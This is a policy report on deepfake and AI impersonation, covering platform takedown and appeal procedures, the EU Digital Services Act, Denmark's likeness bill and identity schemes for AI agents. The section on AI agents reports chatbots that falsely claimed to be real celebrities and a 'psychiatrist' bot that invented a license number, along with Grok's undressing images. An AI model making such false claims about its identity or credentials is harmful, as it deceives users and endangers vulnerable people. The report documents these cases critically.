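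A month before the test began, a Facebook user posted a video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário appeared to recommend a gambling app called Plinko. The video claimed that average players earned more than a schoolteacher or a bus driver in Brazil. The lips did not match the words, and the download link led to a different game. The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) records that the video drew more than 600,000 views and over 50 reports. Meta sent neither the complaint that reached the Board nor the appeal that followed it to a human reviewer.

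The user had also paid to promote the post. Meta disabled the advertisement for breaking its advertising rules but left the post online. It removed the post only after the Board chose the case, and then conceded that leaving it up had been a mistake.

Meta's ordinary reviewers could not enforce the rule that the video broke. Only specialist teams could remove a post for impersonating a famous person to defraud people, because, Meta said, someone had to confirm that the celebrity had not endorsed the product. The Board replied that many fakes are obvious without that check. It concluded that Meta was probably allowing a large amount of scam content to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements, whose makers often have a contact at Meta who can correct a mistake.

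Meta's concern is reasonable for a well-made fake, since a reviewer cannot know what contracts a footballer has signed, but it does not explain why Meta left this one up. The Board searched Meta's advertising library and found more than 3,900 active advertisements for "Plinko app", about 3,500 of them with video. Several showed similar AI endorsements, including some by a fake Cristiano Ronaldo. Not all of the advertisements contained deepfakes, but deepfakes were evidently not rare.

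The Board recommended that Meta let ordinary reviewers enforce the rule, using signs such as lip movements that don't match the audio. It also suggested that Meta check the underlying post whenever it disables an advertisement made from it. Meta had to remove the video and gave the uploader a strike, but it was free to reject the wider recommendation. *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, Meta's published response, lists the status as "Assessing Feasibility". More than a year after the Ronaldo decision, the Board still criticized Meta's rules on deepfakes in the Scottish councillor's case.

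### When the platform earns money from the fake

A platform has less excuse for a fake advertisement than for a fake post, because it can review the advertisement before anyone sees it, takes payment from the advertiser, and uses software to pick the audience. Software that selects people likely to click will tend to show a scam to those most likely to fall for it.

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertising for scams and banned goods. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the chance of fraud at 95 percent or more, and charged higher prices to those it suspected but did not ban. Under that policy, 100 advertisers who each had a 90 percent chance of being fraudsters would all pay more and keep advertising, although about 90 of them would be running scams.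 Meta said the documents gave a selective view of its work and the revenue estimate was too broad.

American regulators have so far mostly pursued the impersonators. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, in force since 1 April 2024, prohibits posing as a government, a business, or their officials or agents. Using a fake bank spokesman would violate the rule, but using a fake Ronaldo to recommend a game probably would not, because he isn't presented as speaking for a business that the fraudster is impersonating.

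The FTC's *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) would prohibit the impersonation of individuals and extend liability to companies that supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that these will be used for impersonation. The agency held a hearing in January 2025, according to Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, but has not adopted the changes.

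On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on the platforms' part in these scams. It was considering whether to update the rule, or take other action, against the systems that optimize advertising. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's criticism that platforms profit from optimizing ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". According to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*, the agency thinks technology companies can "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

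The announcement proposed no specific duties (*FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role*, 2026), and comments closed on 30 November. The existing rule took effect about two years and three months after the same early stage, so a new one might take effect around the end of 2028. Platforms would probably argue that Section 230 protects them because someone else wrote the advertisements. The focus on optimization may help the FTC answer that argument, since platforms themselves choose who sees an advertisement.

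Requiring platforms to check advertisers would also work better against advertisements that impersonate people or organizations than a faster complaint procedure would. A complaint can come only after someone has seen the advertisement, and by then some viewers may have lost money.

### How often reports succeed

No independent test of YouTube's likeness tool seems to exist. A researcher could run one much as the Michigan team tested X in 2024, by enrolling volunteers, uploading harmless fakes of them, and recording which fakes the tool found and how YouTube responded to each removal request.

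The available figures for other reporting channels show poor results. During Ireland's 2025 election, platforms acted on only half of the AI-generated items flagged even by monitors with a special channel. The documents that Reuters obtained included an estimate from 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of about 100,000 valid reports a week. The estimate came from Meta's own safety staff, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Those reports concerned fraudsters who messaged users, so the rate for fake videos could be quite different.

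Ordinary people have fewer ways than public figures to get a platform's decision reviewed. In June 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a sexualized deepfake. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* notes that public figures can more easily get the police or the press involved.

Wrongly accused uploaders have a similar problem. In October 2026, Media Nov Records used an automated tool to claim that it owned Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a Bulgarian folk song. YouTube took down the video, which had 125,000 views, put a strike on her channel and rejected two appeals. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's reporting, the company dropped its claim within minutes of a reporter's email. This was a copyright dispute, and YouTube may handle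 likeness disputes more carefully. But creators had already complained in November 2025 that YouTube was rejecting appeals within minutes.

Shokin, Taylor-Robinson and Catherine Connolly all got results after a journalist or fact-checker intervened. Their cases show that the same complaint can fail through the official form and succeed within hours, or even minutes, once the company expects press coverage. Reporters write about cases they were involved in, so these examples are not evidence of how often platforms correct their mistakes without a reporter's involvement.

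## European Union: notices, outside appeals and Denmark's likeness bill

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets both the person who complains about a post and the person who uploaded it appeal a platform's decision, either to the platform or to an independent outside body. The Act has applied in full since February 2024. It governs how platforms handle complaints about illegal content. Other EU laws and the laws of the 27 member states determine which content is illegal, and those laws treat digital replicas very differently.

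### From notice to outside appeal

| Article | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Anyone who finds illegal content | Sends an electronic notice with the reasons why the content is illegal, its exact location, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith |
| 17 | The platform | Tells the uploader why it removed or demoted a post or suspended an account, and how to appeal |
| 20 | The uploader or the complainant | Can appeal to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months; software alone may not decide the appeal |
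| 21 | The uploader or the complainant | Can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified |
| 22 | A trusted flagger, an organization that a national regulator has recognized | Sends notices that the platform must handle first |
| 23 | The platform | After a warning, suspends people who often post obviously illegal content, and stops processing notices from people who often send obviously unfounded ones |

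Articles 16 and 17 apply to any service that stores what its users post. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt from the rest, so a victim cannot force a small site into an outside appeal.

Article 16 requires platforms to decide on notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but it sets no deadline in hours, unlike the 48-hour American rule on intimate images. Platforms still have a reason to act, because they are protected from liability for users' illegal posts only as long as they do not know about them. A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent service could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination", and the service then has to remove the post promptly or risk liability. An advertisement in which a fake banker promises to double people's money easily meets that test. A fake of a politician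 that might be satire often does not, so a platform can leave it up with less legal risk.

The Act protects a complainant's privacy better than American copyright law does. X passed on the street address of anyone who sent a copyright notice, but Article 17 lets a platform reveal who complained only when strictly necessary. Uploaders can also appeal more easily than under the copyright procedure, because they don't have to accept the jurisdiction of a foreign court. The Act is weak against false complaints, though, because it doesn't penalize a single malicious notice. A platform stops processing notices only from people who frequently send unfounded ones, and someone with many email addresses can start again.

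Only organizations with proven expertise and independence from platforms can become trusted flaggers, but victims can ask them for help. One is the German victim support group HateAid. HateAid (2025) found that Facebook and Instagram removed significantly less of the illegal content reported to them in early 2025 than before, and that YouTube consistently removed only about a third. TikTok and X improved modestly. Some platforms gave no reference number for a complaint, and some had no internal appeal, which makes it hard for victims to follow up or preserve evidence. HateAid campaigns for victims and relies on its own judgment of what is illegal, so platforms might defend some of their refusals. In October 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta was breaking the Act, partly because of how Facebook and Instagram let users report illegal content, as the European Audiovisual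 Observatory noted.

### The same fake under different national laws

Platforms seldom have to consider national law. According to the European Commission, they made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. The law matters when those terms do not cover a fake or when the platform declines to apply them.

A victim then has to explain in the notice which law the fake breaks, and the laws differ by country. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from IP Helpdesk, an EU advice service for businesses, describes the main national approaches. France has made it a crime to distribute an AI-generated version of a person's image or words without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such, and has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes. Italy made it a crime in 2025 to unlawfully distribute AI-generated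 or altered content.

Ireland had no comparable rule when the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly appeared that year. Connolly could have relied on defamation or data protection law, but a moderator would have had trouble applying either in a few minutes. Even under the French rule, the account's owner could have claimed that its name, RTÉ News AI, disclosed the use of AI.

### One case at Appeals Centre Europe

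Users have filed internal appeals against 165 million platform decisions under the Act, and platforms have reversed about 50 million of them, or 30 percent, according to the European Commission. The error rate across all decisions must be much lower, because people appeal mostly when they think the platform was wrong. Still, the number of reversals shows that a first decision is often hard to defend.

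A user who is still dissatisfied can choose an outside body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine of them and explains that users usually pay little or nothing, while the platform pays all the fees if it loses. One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe in Ireland, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) sets out how it deals with a case:

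1. A user in the EU fills in an online form, free of charge, in one of seven languages. The post itself can be in most EU languages.
2. The staff check whether the dispute is within the Centre's scope.
3. They ask the platform for the post, or for the last post that led to an account's suspension, and wait up to 30 days.
4. If the platform sends nothing, the Centre can make a default decision for the user without judging the content. If the complaint concerns a post that is still online, reviewers can follow the link and judge it themselves.
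5. Reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights, and tell both sides.

The decision does not bind the platform, which only has to "engage in good faith".

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope and contained enough information. The monthly number of such cases grew ninefold over the year. Decisions took 65 days on average, slightly longer than a domain name case under the UDRP and too long to stop a post from spreading.

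Reviewers who saw the content overturned the platform's decision 59 percent of the time. They saw it in only 2,907 of the 10,285 cases they decided, and the other 72 percent ended in default decisions. The chance of a real review depended heavily on the kind of dispute:

| Complaint | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned in those |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left a post up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
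| The platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Victims of fakes are in the best position of the three groups because the disputed post is still up for reviewers to see. Someone whose account a platform suspended by mistake, perhaps after false impersonation complaints, will probably get only a default decision.

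### What the figures reveal about impersonation

Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about impersonation, so it has no figures for them. It also excludes disputes about illegal content, so it judges whether a platform followed its own rules, not whether a fake broke national law. Some fakes still qualify in another category. In March 2026 International Media Support, a Danish media organization, complained about a TikTok video that used a fake voice and matching lip movements to make a newsreader appear to report a Russian missile launch. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content. TikTok had still not removed it in mid-April.

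Fraud is the category closest to impersonation for which figures are available. The Centre began accepting complaints about scams in December 2025. By the end of March, reviewers had decided 45 cases in which a platform had left up a suspected scam, and they disagreed with the platform in 36 of them (80 percent), the highest rate for any subject. The sample is small, and people probably bring only the most blatant scams, but the Ronaldo advertisement suggests that some blatant scams stay up on large platforms.

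Other bodies might take an impersonation case. Several on the Commission's list handle fraud, privacy violations or illegal content in general, though none names impersonation as a separate subject. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the reports of five bodies and gives no separate figure for impersonation.

### Winning and getting nothing

Platforms often do not act on decisions against them. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts reported by three anti-hate and media groups, and it sided with the groups in 68 percent of them. It knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The true number may be higher because platforms do not consistently report what they did, but the Centre says they either rejected the decision or did not respond in the rest of these cases.

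Compliance varies greatly by company. The German body User Rights measures how often a platform ends up treating a post as the body recommended, and Eder and colleagues report a rate of close to 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. They also report that complainants got what they wanted, meaning that the platform lifted a restriction or removed the post they had reported, in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta. Two of the article's five writers work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its procedure can work, but that interest is unlikely to have led them to understate the results at Meta.

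User Rights also found platforms' original decisions unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases. This number overstates how often platforms judge posts wrongly. Where a platform had restricted a post and was supposed to supply it for review, User Rights decided 66 percent of the cases without the post, nearly always in the complainant's favor.

A platform that ignores an outside body loses the case but can leave its own decision in place, whereas a domain name holder who does not respond under the UDRP can lose the name. The body cannot fine the platform. However, the Act lists carrying out the bodies' decisions among the ways the largest platforms can reduce the risks their services create, so a record of refusals could count against one of them in a Commission investigation.

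Early settlement seems to work better than a formal decision. Before ruling, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and lets it reverse its decision. Platforms did so in 35.8 percent of completed cases, though the rate was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. An outside appeal may therefore help partly because somebody at the company finally looks at the complaint, as happened with Taylor-Robinson's and Connolly's complaints when the press called.

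### Denmark's section 73a

Denmark wants to give victims a simple law to cite in their notices. In October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill that would add protection against digital imitations to the Danish Copyright Act. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Stampe had seen one of her photographs turned into a video in which she seemed to speak. Impersonators have also used another politician, Karsten Hønge, in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland.

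Denmark had sent a draft to the European Commission the year before. Its section 73a has the following main features:

- **Consent.** Nobody may make a realistic digital imitation of a person's characteristics, such as appearance or voice, available to the public without that person's consent. Making one in private stays legal.
- **Duration.** The protection lasts until 50 years after the person's death, with no need to renew it as under the American NO FAKES bill.
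- **Exceptions.** The rule does not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. It does apply to them if they amount to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.
- **Foreigners.** The rule protects every human being, whatever their nationality.

A separate provision protects performers against imitations of their performances. Organizations get no protection, so RTÉ could not use section 73a against a copy of its studio.

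*The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, Karttunen's briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains how the rule would fit into the Digital Services Act. An Article 16 notice must show why the content is illegal. Today a Danish victim might have to argue from a mixture of criminal, marketing and data protection law. Under section 73a, the victim would have to show only that the imitation is realistic and that they never agreed to it. David Taylor-Robinson, the British professor, could use section 73a too. He knows he never recommended a probiotic, and a moderator would have little to examine.

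The exceptions are harder for a moderator to apply. For a fake video of a politician, the moderator would have to decide whether it is mainly satire and, if so, whether it could seriously endanger anyone. Both questions may well require the detailed legal examination that the Act does not expect of platforms, so a platform that left up a plausible joke after a notice might not be liable. That would protect satire if platforms read the law this way, but a cautious platform might remove the video anyway, because removal brings no fine.

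According to B.T., Stampe says the courts should decide whether something is satire or uses satire as an excuse, though she concedes that drawing the line will be difficult. The platform decides first, and a Danish court will hear the case only if the victim or the satirist sues. The outside bodies are cheaper, but none of the nine on the Commission's list offers proceedings in Danish. Appeals Centre Europe accepts posts in Danish but would not apply section 73a, because it does not judge legality.

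The rule would also apply only in Denmark. Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, acknowledged in the political agreement behind the bill that a post removed in Denmark could remain visible in other countries. Taylor-Robinson could have his double hidden from viewers in Denmark while viewers in Britain could still watch it. The ministry expects platforms to take notices seriously within Denmark, since both the national regulator and the Commission can fine a platform that fails in its duties under the Act, for example by not responding to a notice.

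### Has Denmark adopted it?

The Danish plan was not yet law when the minister introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October 2026, although many reports since the summer of 2025 had described it as if it were. A broad group of parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, and the draft set 1 July 2026 as its starting date. IP Helpdesk still called it a proposal on 1 June 2026. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) confirms that the bill kept the exception for satire and its limit on dangerous misinformation. Stampe hoped that it would take effect at the new year.

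It is safest to treat section 73a as a bill, because no report of a final vote had appeared by early December. *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026), an article dated 7 December and sponsored by the law firm where Olson is a partner, refers to a "new deepfake regime". That phrase could mean that parliament had just voted, but it could equally anticipate the vote.

### Property or personality?

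Putting faces in a copyright act is unusual because copyright protects original works, and nobody creates their own face in that sense. According to Karttunen, the Danish government accepts this in the notes to the draft, where it says it does not intend to give citizens a new copyright. Karttunen writes that the bill seems to supplement Denmark's unwritten rules on personality rights, perhaps by putting them into a statute.

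A Dutch proposal would treat a person's likeness more like property by giving each person a neighboring right in deepfakes of themselves. Neighboring rights are the rights related to copyright that performers and record producers hold in recordings, and their owners typically earn money by licensing them. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) traces the proposal to an October 2024 article, which Rosemarijn Dral, a member of the Dutch parliament, turned into a proposal of her own.

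Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright professor, criticized both plans in August 2025 under the title "Right idea, wrong legal framework". A question to the Danish minister that October, recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), asks how a law meant to stop people from sharing imitations can belong in a legal framework that traditionally encourages sharing through licenses and payment.

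Whether the law treats likeness as property or as a personality right could matter most to people who sign contracts. People who own their likeness as property can license or perhaps sell it, but a studio may end up controlling it, as American critics fear will happen under the NO FAKES bill. A personality right stays with the person, who can often withdraw consent, but this leaves performers with less to offer a buyer. Actors and singers have an interest in a right they can trade, while most other victims just want the fake removed.

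Whether a likeness right is classed as copyright or a personality right affects removal in the United States because of Section 230, but it makes little difference in Europe. The Digital Services Act covers any illegal content, so a notice based on either right works equally well. This weakens the case for using Denmark's Copyright Act to protect likenesses.

The remaining possible advantage comes from Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which requires large content-sharing platforms to try to keep out works that their owners have identified, as well as remove them after a complaint. If that duty covered faces, platforms would have to search new uploads for them, as YouTube does for people who enroll. The Danish minister was asked why the government had linked its proposal to Article 17 at all. A court would probably not extend the duty to ordinary people's faces, because the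 directive protects works and certain recordings, and the ministry itself says that the new right is not a copyright.

Some experts doubt that Denmark needs a new right and would rather improve enforcement. Karttunen notes that Denmark's criminal code already prohibits identity theft, its marketing law prohibits unauthorized commercial use of a person's picture, and EU data protection law also applies. The results at Meta support the focus on enforcement, because a better legal argument does not help much if the company ignores the outside bodies that accept it. But a fine for ignoring illegal content is a stronger threat than an outside body's opinion, and a clear national rule makes it easier to prove that the content was illegal.

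Ministers from every EU member state except Hungary, and from five other European countries, signed a declaration that citizens must have protection against digital replicas made without their consent. The Danish culture minister said that Ireland intended to follow the Danish rules, which would give someone in Connolly's position the grounds for complaint that Irish law lacked.

### Russmedia and checks before publication

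Data protection law turned out to be stronger than many lawyers had assumed. In December 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case about a fake advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. According to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025), someone posted the advertisement on 1 August 2018. It claimed that a woman was offering sexual services and showed her photographs and telephone number without her permission.

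Russmedia removed the advertisement less than an hour after the woman complained, which is fast by the standard of any takedown law, but other websites had already copied it and kept it online. She sued Russmedia for damages. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that she won in the first court and lost on appeal, where the judges treated the company as a mere host. A higher Romanian court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

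The Court held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the woman's data, which is the term in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The company's terms allowed it to copy, distribute and change what users posted, so it was publishing the advertisements partly for its own commercial purposes. Information about a person's sex life counts as sensitive under the GDPR, and the Court treated it as sensitive even though it was false. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) and the summary by PwC's *ECJ* set out what a marketplace now has to do before it publishes an advertisement:

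1. Identify advertisements that contain sensitive data.
2. Check whether the advertiser is the person whose data appear.
3. If not, check whether that person has given explicit consent.
4. Refuse the advertisement if there is no consent, unless another exception in the GDPR applies.

The marketplace must also take security measures to prevent such advertisements from being copied to other sites. The safe harbor for hosts does not exempt it from these duties.

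This reverses the order of every takedown procedure, because the advertiser has to prove a right to use someone's picture before the advertisement is published. Advertisers cannot stay anonymous, since an operator has to know who they are to check whether they are the person in the photograph. The operator also has to screen every advertisement to find the sensitive ones, which is difficult to reconcile with the EU's rule against requiring services to monitor everything their users post. The Court, however, did not regard its requirements as general monitoring.

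Woods (2025) notes that some observers think the judgment reshapes the duties of online operators in the EU, while others question whether it applies beyond its own facts, which involved a marketplace, paid and free advertisements, and sensitive data. An advertisement in which a fake Ronaldo recommends a gambling app contains no information about his health, politics or sex life, so the four steps would probably not have stopped it. The judgment fits sexual deepfakes well because they concern a person's sex life.

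It is less clear whether the judgment also covers ordinary posts on social networks. Networks' terms often give them rights over users' content much like Russmedia's, and posts about health and politics are common. If the same duties applied, a network would have to establish who appears in a vast number of posts before publishing them. Courts may avoid that result by distinguishing advertising sites from services where people mainly talk to one another, but the judgment does not make that distinction.

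### The ban on "nudifier" tools

In May 2026, a few months after users flooded X with images in which Grok had digitally undressed people, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states also agreed to ban nudifier tools under the EU's AI Act from 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safeguards against such use.

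The safeguards requirement matters for general tools like Grok, whose maker can truthfully say it did not design the product to undress people. The requirement's effect will depend largely on which safeguards regulators consider reasonable when users keep finding ways around them. The AI Act's fines for prohibited practices reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of $500,000 under Minnesota's suspended law.

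The ban does not remove existing pictures. A victim can report a tool to a national authority, which can act against the company behind it, but the victim must still send an Article 16 notice for each place where the picture has appeared.

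## AI agents that pose as people or organizations

Takedown procedures in the United States, India and the European Union begin with a victim identifying specific content, such as a link, a picture or a video. An AI agent that impersonates someone may leave nothing like this to report, because each conversation is new and most are private. Domain name arbitration fits the problem better, because a panel can take away an address regardless of what its holder says there, and most agents need an address of some sort.

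### Documented cases

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov", then used AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impersonator contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails. The State Department thought the impersonator probably wanted information or access to accounts, and began warning its partners about fake accounts, according to Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*.

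The display name looked like an official email address, but Signal users can choose any display name. Nobody had registered a misleading domain name, so there was no domain to challenge under the UDRP. The known messages were voicemails and texts, and a person using a voice-cloning tool may have written and sent them. The case is therefore better evidence of how impersonators reach their targets than of what an AI agent can do on its own.

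In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of stars including Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway. Users had made many of them with a Meta tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three. During several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real people, and routinely made sexual advances and suggested meeting. The OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025) classes the episode as an incident that caused actual harm.

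Meta's rules prohibit "direct impersonation", but a spokesman said that celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labeled them as parodies. Some of the characters had no label, and others claimed to be the star despite having one. Meta removed the employee's chatbots shortly after Reuters began trying them. By then they had collected more than 10 million interactions, though not all of the bots posed as celebrities. Meta deleted about a dozen more bots just before the article appeared.

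Character.AI, a service on which users create characters for other people to talk to, has hosted both bots that impersonate real people and invented characters that falsely claim a profession. In October 2024 Drew Crecente discovered a bot with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. The company deleted it after Crecente's brother complained publicly on X. In spring 2026 a Pennsylvania state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the bot he felt sad, empty and tired. It raised the possibility of depression and offered to book an assessment.

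The investigator asked whether Emilie had a license in Pennsylvania. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the bot said it did and gave an invalid license number. It also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to have a British medical registration. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April. The state sued Character.AI's owner on 1 May, accusing the company itself of practicing medicine without a license.

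That accusation avoids an awkward question, since the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* points out that the supposed doctor was "not a physician or even a human being". Michigan Public (2026) reported that Character.AI's bots present themselves as fictional characters, so the company can argue that nobody should have taken Emilie for a real doctor. But the investigator asked directly about a real license and received a specific answer. Under Pennsylvania law, the state also doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, and the court must order the company to stop if it finds unlicensed practice.

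Fake support desks are probably the form of impersonation that businesses have most reason to fear, but there is little public evidence that criminals use AI agents to run them. *Scammers pose as airline customer support to help with your complaints* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes fraudsters who look for people complaining about airlines on social media, offer to help as the airline's support staff, and steal their credit card details. Fraudsters can do this by hand, but an AI agent could target every complaining passenger at once.

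| Case | Who could complain, and to whom | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Rubio on Signal | The State Department or the people contacted, to Signal or the police | Unknown |
| Meta's celebrity bots | The celebrity or any user, to Meta; the celebrity also to a court, under state law | Some within weeks of Reuters' first tests; their total time online is unknown |
| Jennifer Crecente bot | Her family, to Character.AI | Soon after a public complaint |
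| "Emilie" | Any Pennsylvanian, to the state | Two weeks or more from the state's discovery to its lawsuit; removal date unknown |
| Airline support impostors | The airline or the customer, to the social network | Unknown |

Pennsylvania is unusual in having a public office for such complaints. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* announces a web form, a hotline and an email address for reporting bots that may be practicing a profession without a license, and a 12-person task force to review the reports. The office does not help celebrities whose names are used by bots unless the bots also claim to be licensed professionals, such as doctors.

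### Why a takedown notice fits badly

Anyone who files a notice has to identify where the fake is. For a phone call or a chat on Signal, the impersonated person or organization may have no link to give, and often does not know that the conversation took place. The person who was deceived has the only record, if anyone does. Signal cannot read its users' messages, so it could not check a complaint against them. Meta and Character.AI are better able to check complaints because the conversations run on their own systems.

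Hashes and YouTube's face search do not help much with chatbots, which write a new reply each time and leave no file to match. But the agent's name, its instructions and the account behind it stay the same. A complaint therefore has to target the whole agent, so a mistaken removal stops everything the agent does, not just one post.

Proof is also harder because an agent does not behave the same way in every conversation. Suppose a bot imitating a celebrity tells one user in 20 that it is the real person. A victim who tests it once has a 95 percent chance of missing the claim. The victim needs 59 separate conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Over 10,000 conversations, the same bot would mislead about 500 people. A dishonest operator can make testing even less reliable by having the bot give harmless answers to new accounts.

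The operator may also not have intended the deception. Somebody wrote that Emilie was a doctor of psychiatry, but the state's complaint does not allege that anyone told the bot to claim a Pennsylvania license or gave it a license number. A language model playing a character can invent both the claim and the number. A law that punishes only people who knowingly publish a falsehood is as poorly suited to this case as to Grok's pictures.

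### Identifiers an agent can have

Users and other software need some way to reach an agent, and whoever controls that route can usually close it.

| Identifier | What it shows about the operator | Where a victim can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Control of the domain | The UDRP, if the name contains the victim's trademark |
| Listing in an app or agent store | An account with the store | The store's complaint form |
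| Name in a tool registry | Control of a domain or a developer account | The registry's maintainers |
| Signing key | The same key holder signed each message | Nowhere, unless an authority has certified the key |
| Phone number | A subscription, unless the caller has faked the number | The phone company |

A signing key is a secret number that software uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the messages were all signed with the same key, but this doesn't show who holds it. An impostor can generate a valid key and sign false messages with it. A key helps against impersonation only when someone trustworthy has confirmed who holds it, and several organizations now want to provide that service.

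### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposal to tie every agent to a domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's payment agent instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has set up a lookalike domain with a valid security certificate. The most common kind of certificate proves only that someone controls the domain, so the payment agent cannot tell the impostor from the supplier.

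ANS would add these steps:

1. The operator applies to a registration authority with a domain name, a version number for the software, at least one address where the agent answers, and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain.
3. It issues a certificate for a name such as ans://v1.0.0.myagent.example.com. Any change to the software needs a new version number and a new certificate.
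4. It enters the registration in a public log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
5. Other software checks the certificate before dealing with the agent, and checks the log too if the transaction is risky.

The attacker in the example could complete all these steps with the lookalike domain. The payment agent is safe only if it already knows the supplier's real domain or requires stronger evidence, such as the identifier that companies use in financial markets. ANS makes that evidence optional. An agent also has a display name of up to 64 characters for people to read, but the pre-activation checks that Courtney and colleagues list do not cover it. Two agents on different domains could therefore both be called "Acme Support Agent".

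ANS has no procedure for contested names yet. Courtney and colleagues leave "dispute arbitration", fees and the allocation of names to a future paper on governance. Their design does allow an agent to be hidden temporarily from search services, but only after several independent monitors report that its live records no longer match the log and the authority confirms it. This would catch a genuine agent that someone has hijacked, but not an impostor whose live records match the log.

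If a UDRP panel transferred the domain, the authority would have to revoke the old agent's registration once it detected the change of control. The system is designed to detect changes to a domain's records within 24 hours and to show a certificate as revoked within five minutes. The agent might therefore lose its credentials about a day after the transfer, but the complainant would first have to wait the usual two months. The UDRP usually would not help Acme if a hosting company had given the impostor an address like acme.agenthost.com.

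The published ANS specifications are still drafts, according to the Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, but GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* already explains how to register an agent with the company's own ANS registry. The project joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026 with the support of 11 organizations (Linux Foundation, 2026). The project's steering committee decides on governance, so it would be the natural body to adopt dispute rules.

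A September 2026 survey in the German newsletter Domain Brief, *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, lists half a dozen rival proposals for adding AI agents to the internet's address book. Verisign, which runs .com, has proposed new kinds of domain records that software could use to find agents. Identity Digital wants an identity that stays traceable to a responsible party even if the domain changes hands. A project called Groundmark would have no central registration authority and would use a separate service to confirm who operates an agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, held a special session on the subject in July but had not formed a working group by September.

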